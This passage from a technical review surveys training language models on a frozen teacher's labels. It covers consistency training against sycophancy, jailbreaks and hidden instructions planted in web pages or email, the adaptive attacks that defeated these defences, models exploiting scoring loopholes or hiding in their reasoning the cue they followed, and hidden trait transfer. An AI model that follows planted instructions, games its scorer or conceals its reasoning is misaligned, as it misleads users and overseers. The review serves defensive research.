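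On the other tasks, the student may already have been too consistent for the consistency loss to help. If it gives an answer a probability of 0.8 in both wordings, the loss has nothing to correct, whether the answer is right or wrong. This would match the small gain a pretrained model got from consistency training on Yelp-5.

Rephrasing also creates few of the links between different questions that the expansion theories require, because a rewording of one science question is rarely a rewording of another. Lang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the word that misled their teacher, but a developer can do the same only after finding out what causes the teacher's mistakes.

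## A model trained on its own earlier answers

Rewording a question seldom changes a capable model's answer, which may be why consistency training did not improve results for Burns and colleagues. Other edits to a prompt often change the answer. In sycophancy, a chatbot that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option when the user mentions preferring it. In a jailbreak, a chatbot that refuses a harmful request may comply when the request is placed inside text written to get around the refusal. In both cases the model gives a better answer to the plain prompt. Developers can therefore freeze a copy of the model, store its answers to plain prompts, and train the model to give those answers when the user's preference or the jailbreak text is added.

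Like other uses of stored labels, this method assumes that altering the prompt doesn't change the correct answer. Live labels would provide no training signal, because the student starts as an exact copy of the frozen teacher and already matches it on every altered prompt. The signal comes from the difference between the teacher's answers to the plain and altered prompts.

### Copying the words of the answer

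Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method, known as BCT, with GPT-3.5 Turbo:

1. Give the model a plain multiple-choice question and store its answer. Half the stored answers include step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a remark in which the user suggests one of the options, picked at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the stored answer in reply to the altered question.

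The loss is the cross-entropy on each token of the stored answer y, given the altered prompt x′ and the tokens before it:

−Σ ln q(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over positions t.

Chua and colleagues trained on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself. A control model trained on plain questions with its own plain answers, which separates the effect of the altered prompts from that of further fine-tuning. The measure was how much more often a model picks a particular wrong option when the prompt points to it than when nothing does. The test questions came from datasets that the training had not used, and eight of the nine kinds of cue were new to the model. The results for some of them, in percentage points, were:

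| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks whether the model is sure | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example carries a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
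| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The control accounts for about a third of the gain on the trained cue, and a similar share on the untrained ones. One of two responses always comes first, so no prompt is without an order cue, and the model could not learn to ignore order as it might ignore a remark. BCT also left the model as sensitive as before to rewordings of the question. Training with dozens of wordings of the user's suggestion reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording.

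Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control scored 61.1%, so the altered prompts probably didn't cause the drop. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's text, mistakes included, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

### Copying the internal state

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared BCT with a method that needs no stored answers. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Irpan and colleagues first ran a small model on prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion and overwrote its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

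Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce such activations by itself. Let h₀ be the frozen model's activations on the plain prompt x and h the student's on the altered prompt x′. The loss is

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖², averaged over layers and token positions.

If a layer's activations at one token are (1.0, 2.0) on the plain prompt and (1.5, 1.0) on the altered one, that token adds 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 to the loss. The two prompts have different lengths, so the loss covers only the run of identical tokens at the end of both. Training on all positions made the model diverge. The loss does not include the answer, so the answer can change only because the model's internal state is different when it starts answering.

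Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One baseline was DPO, with the plain-prompt answer as the preferred response and the altered-prompt answer as the rejected one. The other was ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset of answers from an older model. The table gives the share of wrong suggestions that the model resisted and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in per cent:

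| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resisted | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Older model's answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| BCT | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| ACT | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |

BCT or ACT had the best combined score on four of the five models, and DPO had the best on the smallest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions, BCT gained three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error, with a 2.5-point drop on MMLU.

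BCT and ACT change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations on plain and altered prompts moved further apart, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss.

### Harmful requests and wrongful refusals

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that a model refused when they came plainly and answered when they came in disguise, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They measured compliance on two sets of disguised harmful requests and helpfulness on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of requests answered, in per cent, was:

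| Training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

BCT nearly eliminated compliance on the first set, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. The choice of training examples probably contributed, because every stored answer was a refusal. A model trained only on disguised requests that it should refuse can learn to refuse whatever looks disguised. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out so that they could compare the methods in isolation. The figures are imprecise because the harmless sets contain only 86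 and 105 requests, and they overstate how often the model would refuse ordinary users because those requests were chosen to be misleading.

On Gemma 3 27B, ACT cut compliance on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 56.3%, and the model answered every harmless request in WildJailbreak. BCT cut compliance further, to 11.0%, but the model answered only 89.4% of the harmless requests. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both losses at once gave about the same result as BCT alone.

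### Fresh labels and outdated ones

A developer could instead write a fixed set of good answers once and reuse it for every new model. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a dataset can become outdated. The answers may follow rules the developer has since changed, for example by deciding that the chatbot should answer some medical questions it used to refuse. They may also come from a weaker model, so that the new model learns poorer writing and reasoning along with the intended behaviour. Labels from the model itself avoid the second problem, and they avoid the first as long as the model already follows the new rules on plain prompts. A developer who changes the rules then has to retrain only the model's behaviour on plain prompts, and can use its new answers as labels for the altered prompts.

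Irpan and colleagues did not test the argument about rules, which is a matter of design. Their evidence on datasets written by weaker models is mixed. For sycophancy, the fixed dataset came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score by 24 points. For jailbreaks, it came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older than the student. The model trained on those answers complied with more harmful requests than the BCT model (11.2% against 2.9% on ClearHarm) but also answered more harmless ones (87.5% against 73.1% on WildJailbreak). Its MMLU score was half a point lower, within the margin of error. An old dataset therefore seems to do serious damage when the model that wrote it is much weaker than the student, but little when the two are close in ability.

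### When the plain answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 plain questions wrongly, and training uses 20 altered versions of each question. A perfectly consistent student gives the wrong answer to all 200 versions of those ten questions, including any that the original model got right. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiment by checking that the model's answers to the plain prompts were refusals. They warn that the same training can make a model consistently unsafe.

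Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without that safeguard. They fine-tuned open models to have a known fault, applied consistency training, and measured the fault again. With ACT and BCT they ran 20 trials per fault, on models of up to 20 billion parameters. The average change in the fault's frequency, in percentage points, was:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
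|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of its 20 trials. BCT's increase was less regular and could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with models whose plain answers were usually sound, whereas these models were already sycophantic, often even in their plain answers. Sycophantic answers also resembled each other closely, whereas loophole exploits varied a great deal, which left consistency training less of a fixed habit to reinforce in the loophole case.

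The danger is probably smaller for models already trained as assistants. Across the consistency methods tested, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and stayed level in the assistant versions. However, consistency training raised the faulty models' scores on a test of harmful compliance in 489 of 494 runs. The average rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

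In an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model that exploited loopholes, Africa and Mani also replaced up to half of the labels with another model's answers. Answers from the assistant version of the model before it acquired the fault reduced the loophole-seeking further, while answers from a 70-billion-parameter model made the treatment less effective. The experiment covers only one model with one fault, but it suggests that an earlier sound version of the student can be a better teacher than either the faulty student or a stronger model.

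### When the addition is evidence

Consistency is also the wrong aim if the added text is evidence about the answer. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and a user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says B. The user's opinion multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4, from 0.67 to 2.67, so the model should now give B a probability of 0.73, but a student trained to ignore users' opinions would still give it 0.4.

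Chua and colleagues picked the suggested option at random, so the suggestion was worthless as evidence and ignoring it was correct. Cues that always point to a wrong answer are worse, because they teach the model to avoid the suggested option. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) compares the two kinds of training data in a model with 4 billion parameters. After training only on misleading cues, the model did well when a cue was wrong and badly when it was right. An even mix of correct and misleading cues gave balanced results. Irpan and colleagues describe the suggestions in their sycophancy training as incorrect, and their test contained only wrong suggestions, so it could not detect this shortcut.

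Other training against sycophancy can also make models reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a hesitant user gave models the correct answer after they had answered a question wrongly. After ordinary fine-tuning on data meant to reduce sycophancy, the models accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections.

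Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to teach four open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, and then gave the models reference notes that contradicted their wrong answers. On a fact-checking dataset, the training lowered the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers by 53.7 points. Training on both behaviours together largely solved the problem in that case. The rate of giving up correct answers still fell by 26.4 points, and the model used the notes as well as before. But across the four models and four datasets, joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations.

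The pattern extends to models that nobody has trained in this way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked models factual questions and added a contrary answer, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half of the added answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, although it also ignored most of the good evidence. Instructions and other quick remedies against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones. Shapira and colleagues did not test BCT or ACT, so it is unknown how much evidence those methods teach a model to ignore.

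One way to limit the damage is to alter only the part of the prompt that should not affect the answer. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, but the same text may contain instructions the agent needs, such as a step for confirming a password change. Dhouib and colleagues found that agents trained with earlier defences sometimes stopped at such a step. They therefore had the frozen model create tasks that depend on legitimate instructions, complete them, and write hostile additions to the material. The student then trains on the altered material, with the legitimate instructions still in place, to continue as the frozen model did before the additions.

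After training, the share of successful attacks on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 39.5% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack. The model completed 83.5% of its tasks without an attack, compared with 84.5% before training and 77.3% after a rival method based on DPO. Dhouib and colleagues note that the student still inherits the original model's errors.

### Other models and unfamiliar additions

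Studies from 2026 confirm the basic effect but differ on how far it carries over. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two models with BCT on one kind of misleading cue and tested them on six. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue in both models. It also reduced the average influence of the other five cues in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons at length before answering. This was mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became more susceptible to the only cue that spanned several conversation turns.

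BCT also made the models less likely to mention the cue in their written reasoning when they followed it. The stored answer to a plain prompt never mentions a cue, so training towards its exact words discourages any mention, including an honest one. Someone reading the reasoning to learn why the model chose its answer would then miss the cause. A control trained on pairs of identical plain prompts showed that the consistency objective, not fine-tuning in general, caused this. Chua and colleagues had found few such mentions in GPT-3.5 even before training, so training could not reduce them much.

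Imran and colleagues propose matching how often a behaviour occurs instead of matching the text. Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of its answers to the altered prompt and 5% of its answers to the plain one. With p for the first rate and p₀ for the second, each answer to the altered prompt earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(B − p),

where B is 1 if the answer follows the suggestion and 0 if not. An answer that follows it earns −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and one that doesn't earns 0.14. The reward reaches zero when the rates match, and the wording of the reasoning does not affect it. On the untrained cues this did as well as BCT in Llama and better in GPT-OSS, without making the models mention the cues less. It needed only 64 questions where BCT needed about 2,000, but each question required 256 sampled answers.

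The ranking of BCT and ACT also depends on the model and the test. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared them on five models that reason before answering. Both usually worked well against fixed collections of jailbreaks and hidden instructions. They then trained a separate model to find additions that defeat each defence, and ACT was the better defence in most cases. For GPT-OSS-20B, for example, 4.4% of the hidden-instruction attacks in one fixed test succeeded with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. When the attacker was adaptive, 57.4% succeeded with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

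A likely reason is that BCT trains the whole sequence of reasoning and answer, whereas ACT trains the model's state at the few tokens just before the reasoning begins. When Shah and colleagues replaced a trained model's reasoning with text that favoured compliance, the BCT model often followed it, while the ACT model still refused. ACT reduced general ability by a few more points than BCT did, and neither method protected the Gemma model from the adaptive attacker's hidden instructions.

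Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that training against one problem can reduce or worsen a quite different one. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT trained only on jailbreaks cut the influence of users' suggestions by 58%. BCT trained to keep the model calm when users repeatedly reject its answers did so but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused. ACT made the model's reaction to repeated rejection worse, and no method they tried improved results on one existing sycophancy test. BCT trained on jailbreaks also failed to reduce the success rate of disguised harmful requests from ClearHarm (51%, against 49% before training), although Irpan and colleagues had reported a large drop for the same model on requests from the same collection.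 The untrained model's rates differ between the two studies, so the studies probably used different disguises, and BCT may protect much better against familiar ones.

### The confidence of the copied answers

None of these studies varies only the temperature of the copied answers. Chua and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt at a temperature of 1. Each token is then a hard label, but over many prompts the labels reflect the model's uncertainty. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, about 30% of the stored answers are B. Africa and Mani's version of BCT also trains on answers sampled from the model.

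Dhouib and colleagues come closest to comparing soft and hard labels. They store the teacher's probabilities for the likeliest tokens at each position and combine the rest into a single value. On 500 ordinary questions, the student's next-token probabilities diverged from the original model's by only 0.001. The divergence was 44 times as large after ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples, and 29 times as large after DPO. But these methods differ in both training objective and targets, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from keeping the teacher's uncertainty.

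Africa and Mani also tried methods that favour confident answers, though on prompts without misleading additions. In one, they sampled three answers and trained on the one with the highest average log-probability, which has an effect similar to sharpening. This raised sycophancy by 4.2 points. Training on a single answer built from the most probable token at each step, equivalent to a temperature of 0, lowered it by 0.7 points. In a test on loophole-seeking, choosing the most confident of up to 16 answers was not consistently better than choosing one at random.

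These results don't settle what sharpening would do to BCT, but it could make a model's common faults more common. If a model gives bad advice in 60% of its replies to a plain prompt, training on labels sampled at T = 1 carries that rate over to the altered prompts. If we treat replies as either good or bad, sharpening those two probabilities at T = 0.5 raises the bad share to 69%, and keeping only the more common kind raises it to 100%.

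## When the teacher's errors are systematic

Sharpening can make a teacher's consistent mistakes worse while the usual measures of label quality improve. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its top answer a probability of 0.7. On 90% of the questions that answer is right. The other 10% share some feature that misleads the teacher, and there its top answer is always wrong. The developer judges the labels by their accuracy and their log loss, which is −ln of the probability on the true answer, averaged over the questions. Sharpening changes the labels like this:

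| Temperature | Probability of the true answer, 90% group | Probability of the true answer, 10% group | Average log loss | Log loss in the 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 1.86 |
| 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 3.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 8.47 |

Sharpening never changes the top answer, so accuracy is 90% in every row. Average log loss is lower at T = 0.25 than at T = 1, so a developer comparing the two on that measure would choose to sharpen, even though this lowers the probability of the true answer in the 10% group from 0.30 to 0.03. At T = 0.39 the average log loss is lowest and the labels look perfectly calibrated, because their confidence is 0.9 and 90% of them are right. However, the labels in the 10% group have the same confidence and are all wrong.

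A student that initially answers the misleading questions correctly also gets a stronger push away from the correct answers, as in the earlier comparison with the confidence loss.

Strong augmentation adds to the damage if the misleading inputs have only each other as neighbours, like the hairless dogs that the teacher calls cats. With 100 such photographs and 20 distorted versions of each, the student trains on 2,000 wrongly labelled examples. Augmentation can also remove a warning sign. If the teacher answers "cat" on 15 distorted versions of a hairless dog and "dog" on the other five, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the label. A student that fits the stored label answers "cat" on all 20, whereas live labels would preserve the five "dog" answers.

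### Equal error rates, different patterns

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a teacher's errors matters when the error rate stays the same. They first trained linear classifiers as teachers and students on a mid-sized model's internal representation of the SciQ science questions. Each teacher used only the first 10 to 1,000 numbers in the representation, and teacher accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%. The students used the whole representation, so they could reproduce any teacher exactly. The students improved little on their teachers and agreed with them more often than the teachers were right.

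The researchers then randomly flipped some of the true labels until they were only as accurate as the teachers' labels. Students trained on these were much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of the teacher that used 300 numbers, and the students ended up close to that teacher's accuracy of about 80%. If a tenth of such a teacher's labels flip at random, only 74% are correct. Training removes the random errors, which brings the student back to about 80%, but leaves the systematic ones.

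In experiments with fine-tuned language models, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each of three datasets, all with the same error rate as a real weak model's labels. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a strong model trained on true answers was least sure or most confidently correct. The PGR varied widely between these patterns. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's labels, it often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, it learned the errors much faster, presumably because "give the opposite answer if the question is long" is an easy rule to learn.

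In the most extreme test, they made the weak label trivial to copy by ending every prompt with a stated opinion that the answer was correct or incorrect, matching the weak model's prediction. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original prompts. The 0.046 is uncertain (±0.108) because the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. Since the opinion always matched the label, copying it was the easiest way to fit the data. Chua and colleagues also added opinions to prompts in their consistency training, but the suggested option was random, and the student learned to ignore it.

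Burns and colleagues ran this test because they expect future models to be very good at predicting human raters' judgments, including their mistakes. Today's large models seem to have trouble imitating small models' errors, so the usual weak-to-strong experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

### Spurious correlations

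A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but badly on the minority of birds in unusual places.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed what happens to such errors when a weak teacher trains a strong student. Let ℓ be the share of minority examples in the teacher's labelled data, u their share in the unlabelled data that the student trains on, and t their share in the test data. In their linear model, take the case of plentiful unlabelled data and a student that represents backgrounds quite differently from its teacher. The student's improvement over the teacher in squared error is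 then proportional to

d + m[(t − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²],

where d is the number of background features that the teacher mixes up with features of the bird, and m grows with the distance between the majority and minority groups. Take d = 1, m = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5. If the unlabelled data have the same minority share as the labelled data, the result is 1.2. If the share is only 0.1, the result is −0.6, so the student is worse than its teacher however much unlabelled data it gets.

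The mix of backgrounds in the unlabelled photographs matters because the teacher's errors about backgrounds roughly cancel out on the mix it trained on. If the photographs have the same mix, the errors cancel too, and a student that cannot represent the errors averages them away. If the mix is different, a net error remains and the student learns it.

In experiments with pretrained image classifiers on four datasets, students whose teacher had trained on balanced data improved more over the teacher when the unlabelled data had more minority examples. When the teacher had trained on the original skewed data, students improved on average with equally skewed unlabelled data, but the improvement shrank as that data became more balanced. A developer who collects balanced photographs to counteract a biased teacher may therefore get a smaller improvement over the teacher than one who uses skewed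 photographs.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the examples where it is most confident after the first round. They keep the teacher's labels but use the generalised cross-entropy loss that Burns and colleagues also tried, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and type of imbalance, with mean relative gains of 4.3% to 11.7% across the datasets. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21.1% on Waterbirds, and by 3.8% and 7.7% on the two other datasets where the researchers could measure it.

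With a skewed teacher and balanced unlabelled data, most of the gain came from selecting confident examples. Using all the data lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. The selection tended to drop a larger share of the minority examples, which moved the mix back towards the one the teacher had trained on. This shift fits the theory, but the selection also discards many of the unusual cases the developer had collected. The evidence covers only image classifiers in which just the last layer was trained, on top of frozen pretrained features.

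### Average gains and subgroup losses

A strong teacher can also leave some groups worse off. Suppose distillation raises a student's accuracy from 90% to 93% on common classes, which make up 95% of the data, but lowers it from 60% to 40% on rare classes. Overall accuracy still rises from 88.5% to 90.4%.

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found that distillation can have this effect on classes with few examples, among others. They traced the harm to teacher errors that the student learns and amplifies. Liu and colleagues list four studies from 2023 and 2024 that also found harm to minority groups.

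Sharpening could plausibly add to the problem. If 60% of a set of similar-looking photographs show a common bird and 40% show a rare one, a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 lets the student learn that the rare bird is possible. Sharpening at T = 0.25 lowers the rare bird's probability to 0.16, and a hard label lowers it to zero.

A better teacher doesn't reliably keep systematic errors out of the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examines teachers trained to reduce bias. Their students agreed with them on ordinary test data but often diverged on data where the spurious pattern did not hold, and a teacher's remaining bias could become stronger in the student. Larger teachers did not reduce the effect, but debiasing transferred well when teacher and student were similar in size.

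The harm isn't universal. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares distilled versions of a speech recogniser with their teachers across 27 combinations of model, numerical precision and dataset. Distillation narrowed the gaps between demographic groups in 21 combinations, widened them in four and made almost no difference in two, but it raised the average error rate in all 27. The gaps are ratios, so they can shrink even when every group does worse. If two groups' error rates rise from 10% and 20% to 13% and 24%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.85, even though the difference grows from 10 to 11 percentage points.

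### Traits that pass through harmless-looking labels

A teacher can pass on a trait through labels unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a language model in its system prompt that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

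The trait transfers because teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix that describes how the output on some input responds to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. A gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ, and the dot product of that change with δ is a positive multiple of ‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The argument works for any input, including a list of numbers. Transfer is therefore most consistent when both models come from the same base model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits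 can also pass between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

A teacher can pass on a bias through paraphrases it writes, even though paraphrasing changes the wording that might carry the bias. Gisler and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love a certain animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. One model checked that each paraphrase was faithful, and a second model checked a sample. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh copy trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

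When a teacher with a preference for dolphins reworded sentences about how vicious and ugly dolphins are, its student still came to favour dolphins by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces transfer through paraphrases with Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers. A developer who has the teacher reword the training inputs, as some of the language-model methods described earlier do, may therefore give the teacher's traits another route to the student.

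Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reworded the prompts but kept the teacher's answers, and the students still acquired the trait in many configurations. Neither group had an unrelated model reword the answers, which would be a more direct attempt to remove the signal.

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a different method, penalising the student for drifting from the base model. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then gradually reduced it. When models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on written solutions to mathematics problems, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.32 points to 0.85. The gain in mathematics accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, but Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points of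 its gain. They could not reliably make misalignment transfer, so they have no evidence that the penalty would stop it.

Hidden transfer also appears fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, a student trained under a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The original experiments also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure isn't public, so it is unclear how far the LoRA explanation extends.

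Sharpening doesn't protect against this either. Nief and colleagues varied the temperature at which the teacher generated its numbers. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most probable token, which is equivalent to using hard labels, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that hard labels transfer a preference best when the teacher is very confident in the digits that reveal it.

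Testing the teacher directly for a trait is simple, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for unknown traits. They have the teacher generate datasets for several different tasks, fine-tune the same base model on each, and compare the resulting weight changes. A hidden trait should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the changes from useful skills vary from task to task. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.90 in the trait's direction, and by 2, 8 and 5 in a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 200 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait ranks higher. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and read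 what the model writes.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven tasks, the method recovered the teachers' animal preferences without the preferences being specified in advance, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. It misses traits that are passed on unevenly, and its mathematical guarantee fails for traits that help with the tasks. It also needs several fine-tuning runs and access to the weights.

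### Training against a frozen scorer

When a frozen model scores a student's answers, the student learns to produce answers with high scores, whether or not the scores are accurate. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score than any good answer. An answer picked at random is one of these 0.1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 answers is one 9.5% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise this rate further, because it trains the student to produce the overrated answers more often. The scorer doesn't change during training, so the student can keep exploiting a flaw it finds early.

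Developers usually limit the effect of a teacher's systematic errors by penalising the student for drifting from its starting model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best student multiplies the starting odds of answer A over answer B by e^(r/β), where r is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the teacher is a judge that wrongly gives A a 0.7 chance of being better than B. A reward model that fits this label has r = 0.85, and at β = 1 the odds of the worse answer rise by a factor of 2.3. If the developer sharpens the label at T = 0.25, r becomes 3.39 and the factor is about 30. Sharpening therefore weakens the penalty's effect whether the judge is right or wrong.

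Burns and colleagues didn't train a language model against their weakly supervised reward models, and they leave the robustness of such models to optimisation for future work. Their plan for aligning more capable models assumes either that the learned concepts are robust enough or that developers need only a little optimisation against them.

A judge that scores the student's outputs can also pass on its hidden preferences, though weakly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student language models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the student's base model with a preference for one animal, and each list's score was based on how likely the judge was to write it. The student never saw text from the judge. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, list type and animal, the student's preference moved detectably towards its judge's animal, compared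 with a run whose judge preferred another animal.

These effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 combinations the student's sampled answers did not change measurably. But when Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges biased toward rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some undesirable dispositions appeared in the student's answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different family.

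Looking for flaws before training isn't enough. If one answer in 1,000 is overrated, a random sample of 300 answers from the starting model contains no overrated answers 74% of the time. Having people read the highest-scoring answers at intervals during training is more useful, since any flaw the student exploits will show up there. A second scorer trained on different data can flag answers on which the two scorers disagree. Both checks miss flawed answers that look good to both the people and the second scorer.

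### Reviewing and testing the student

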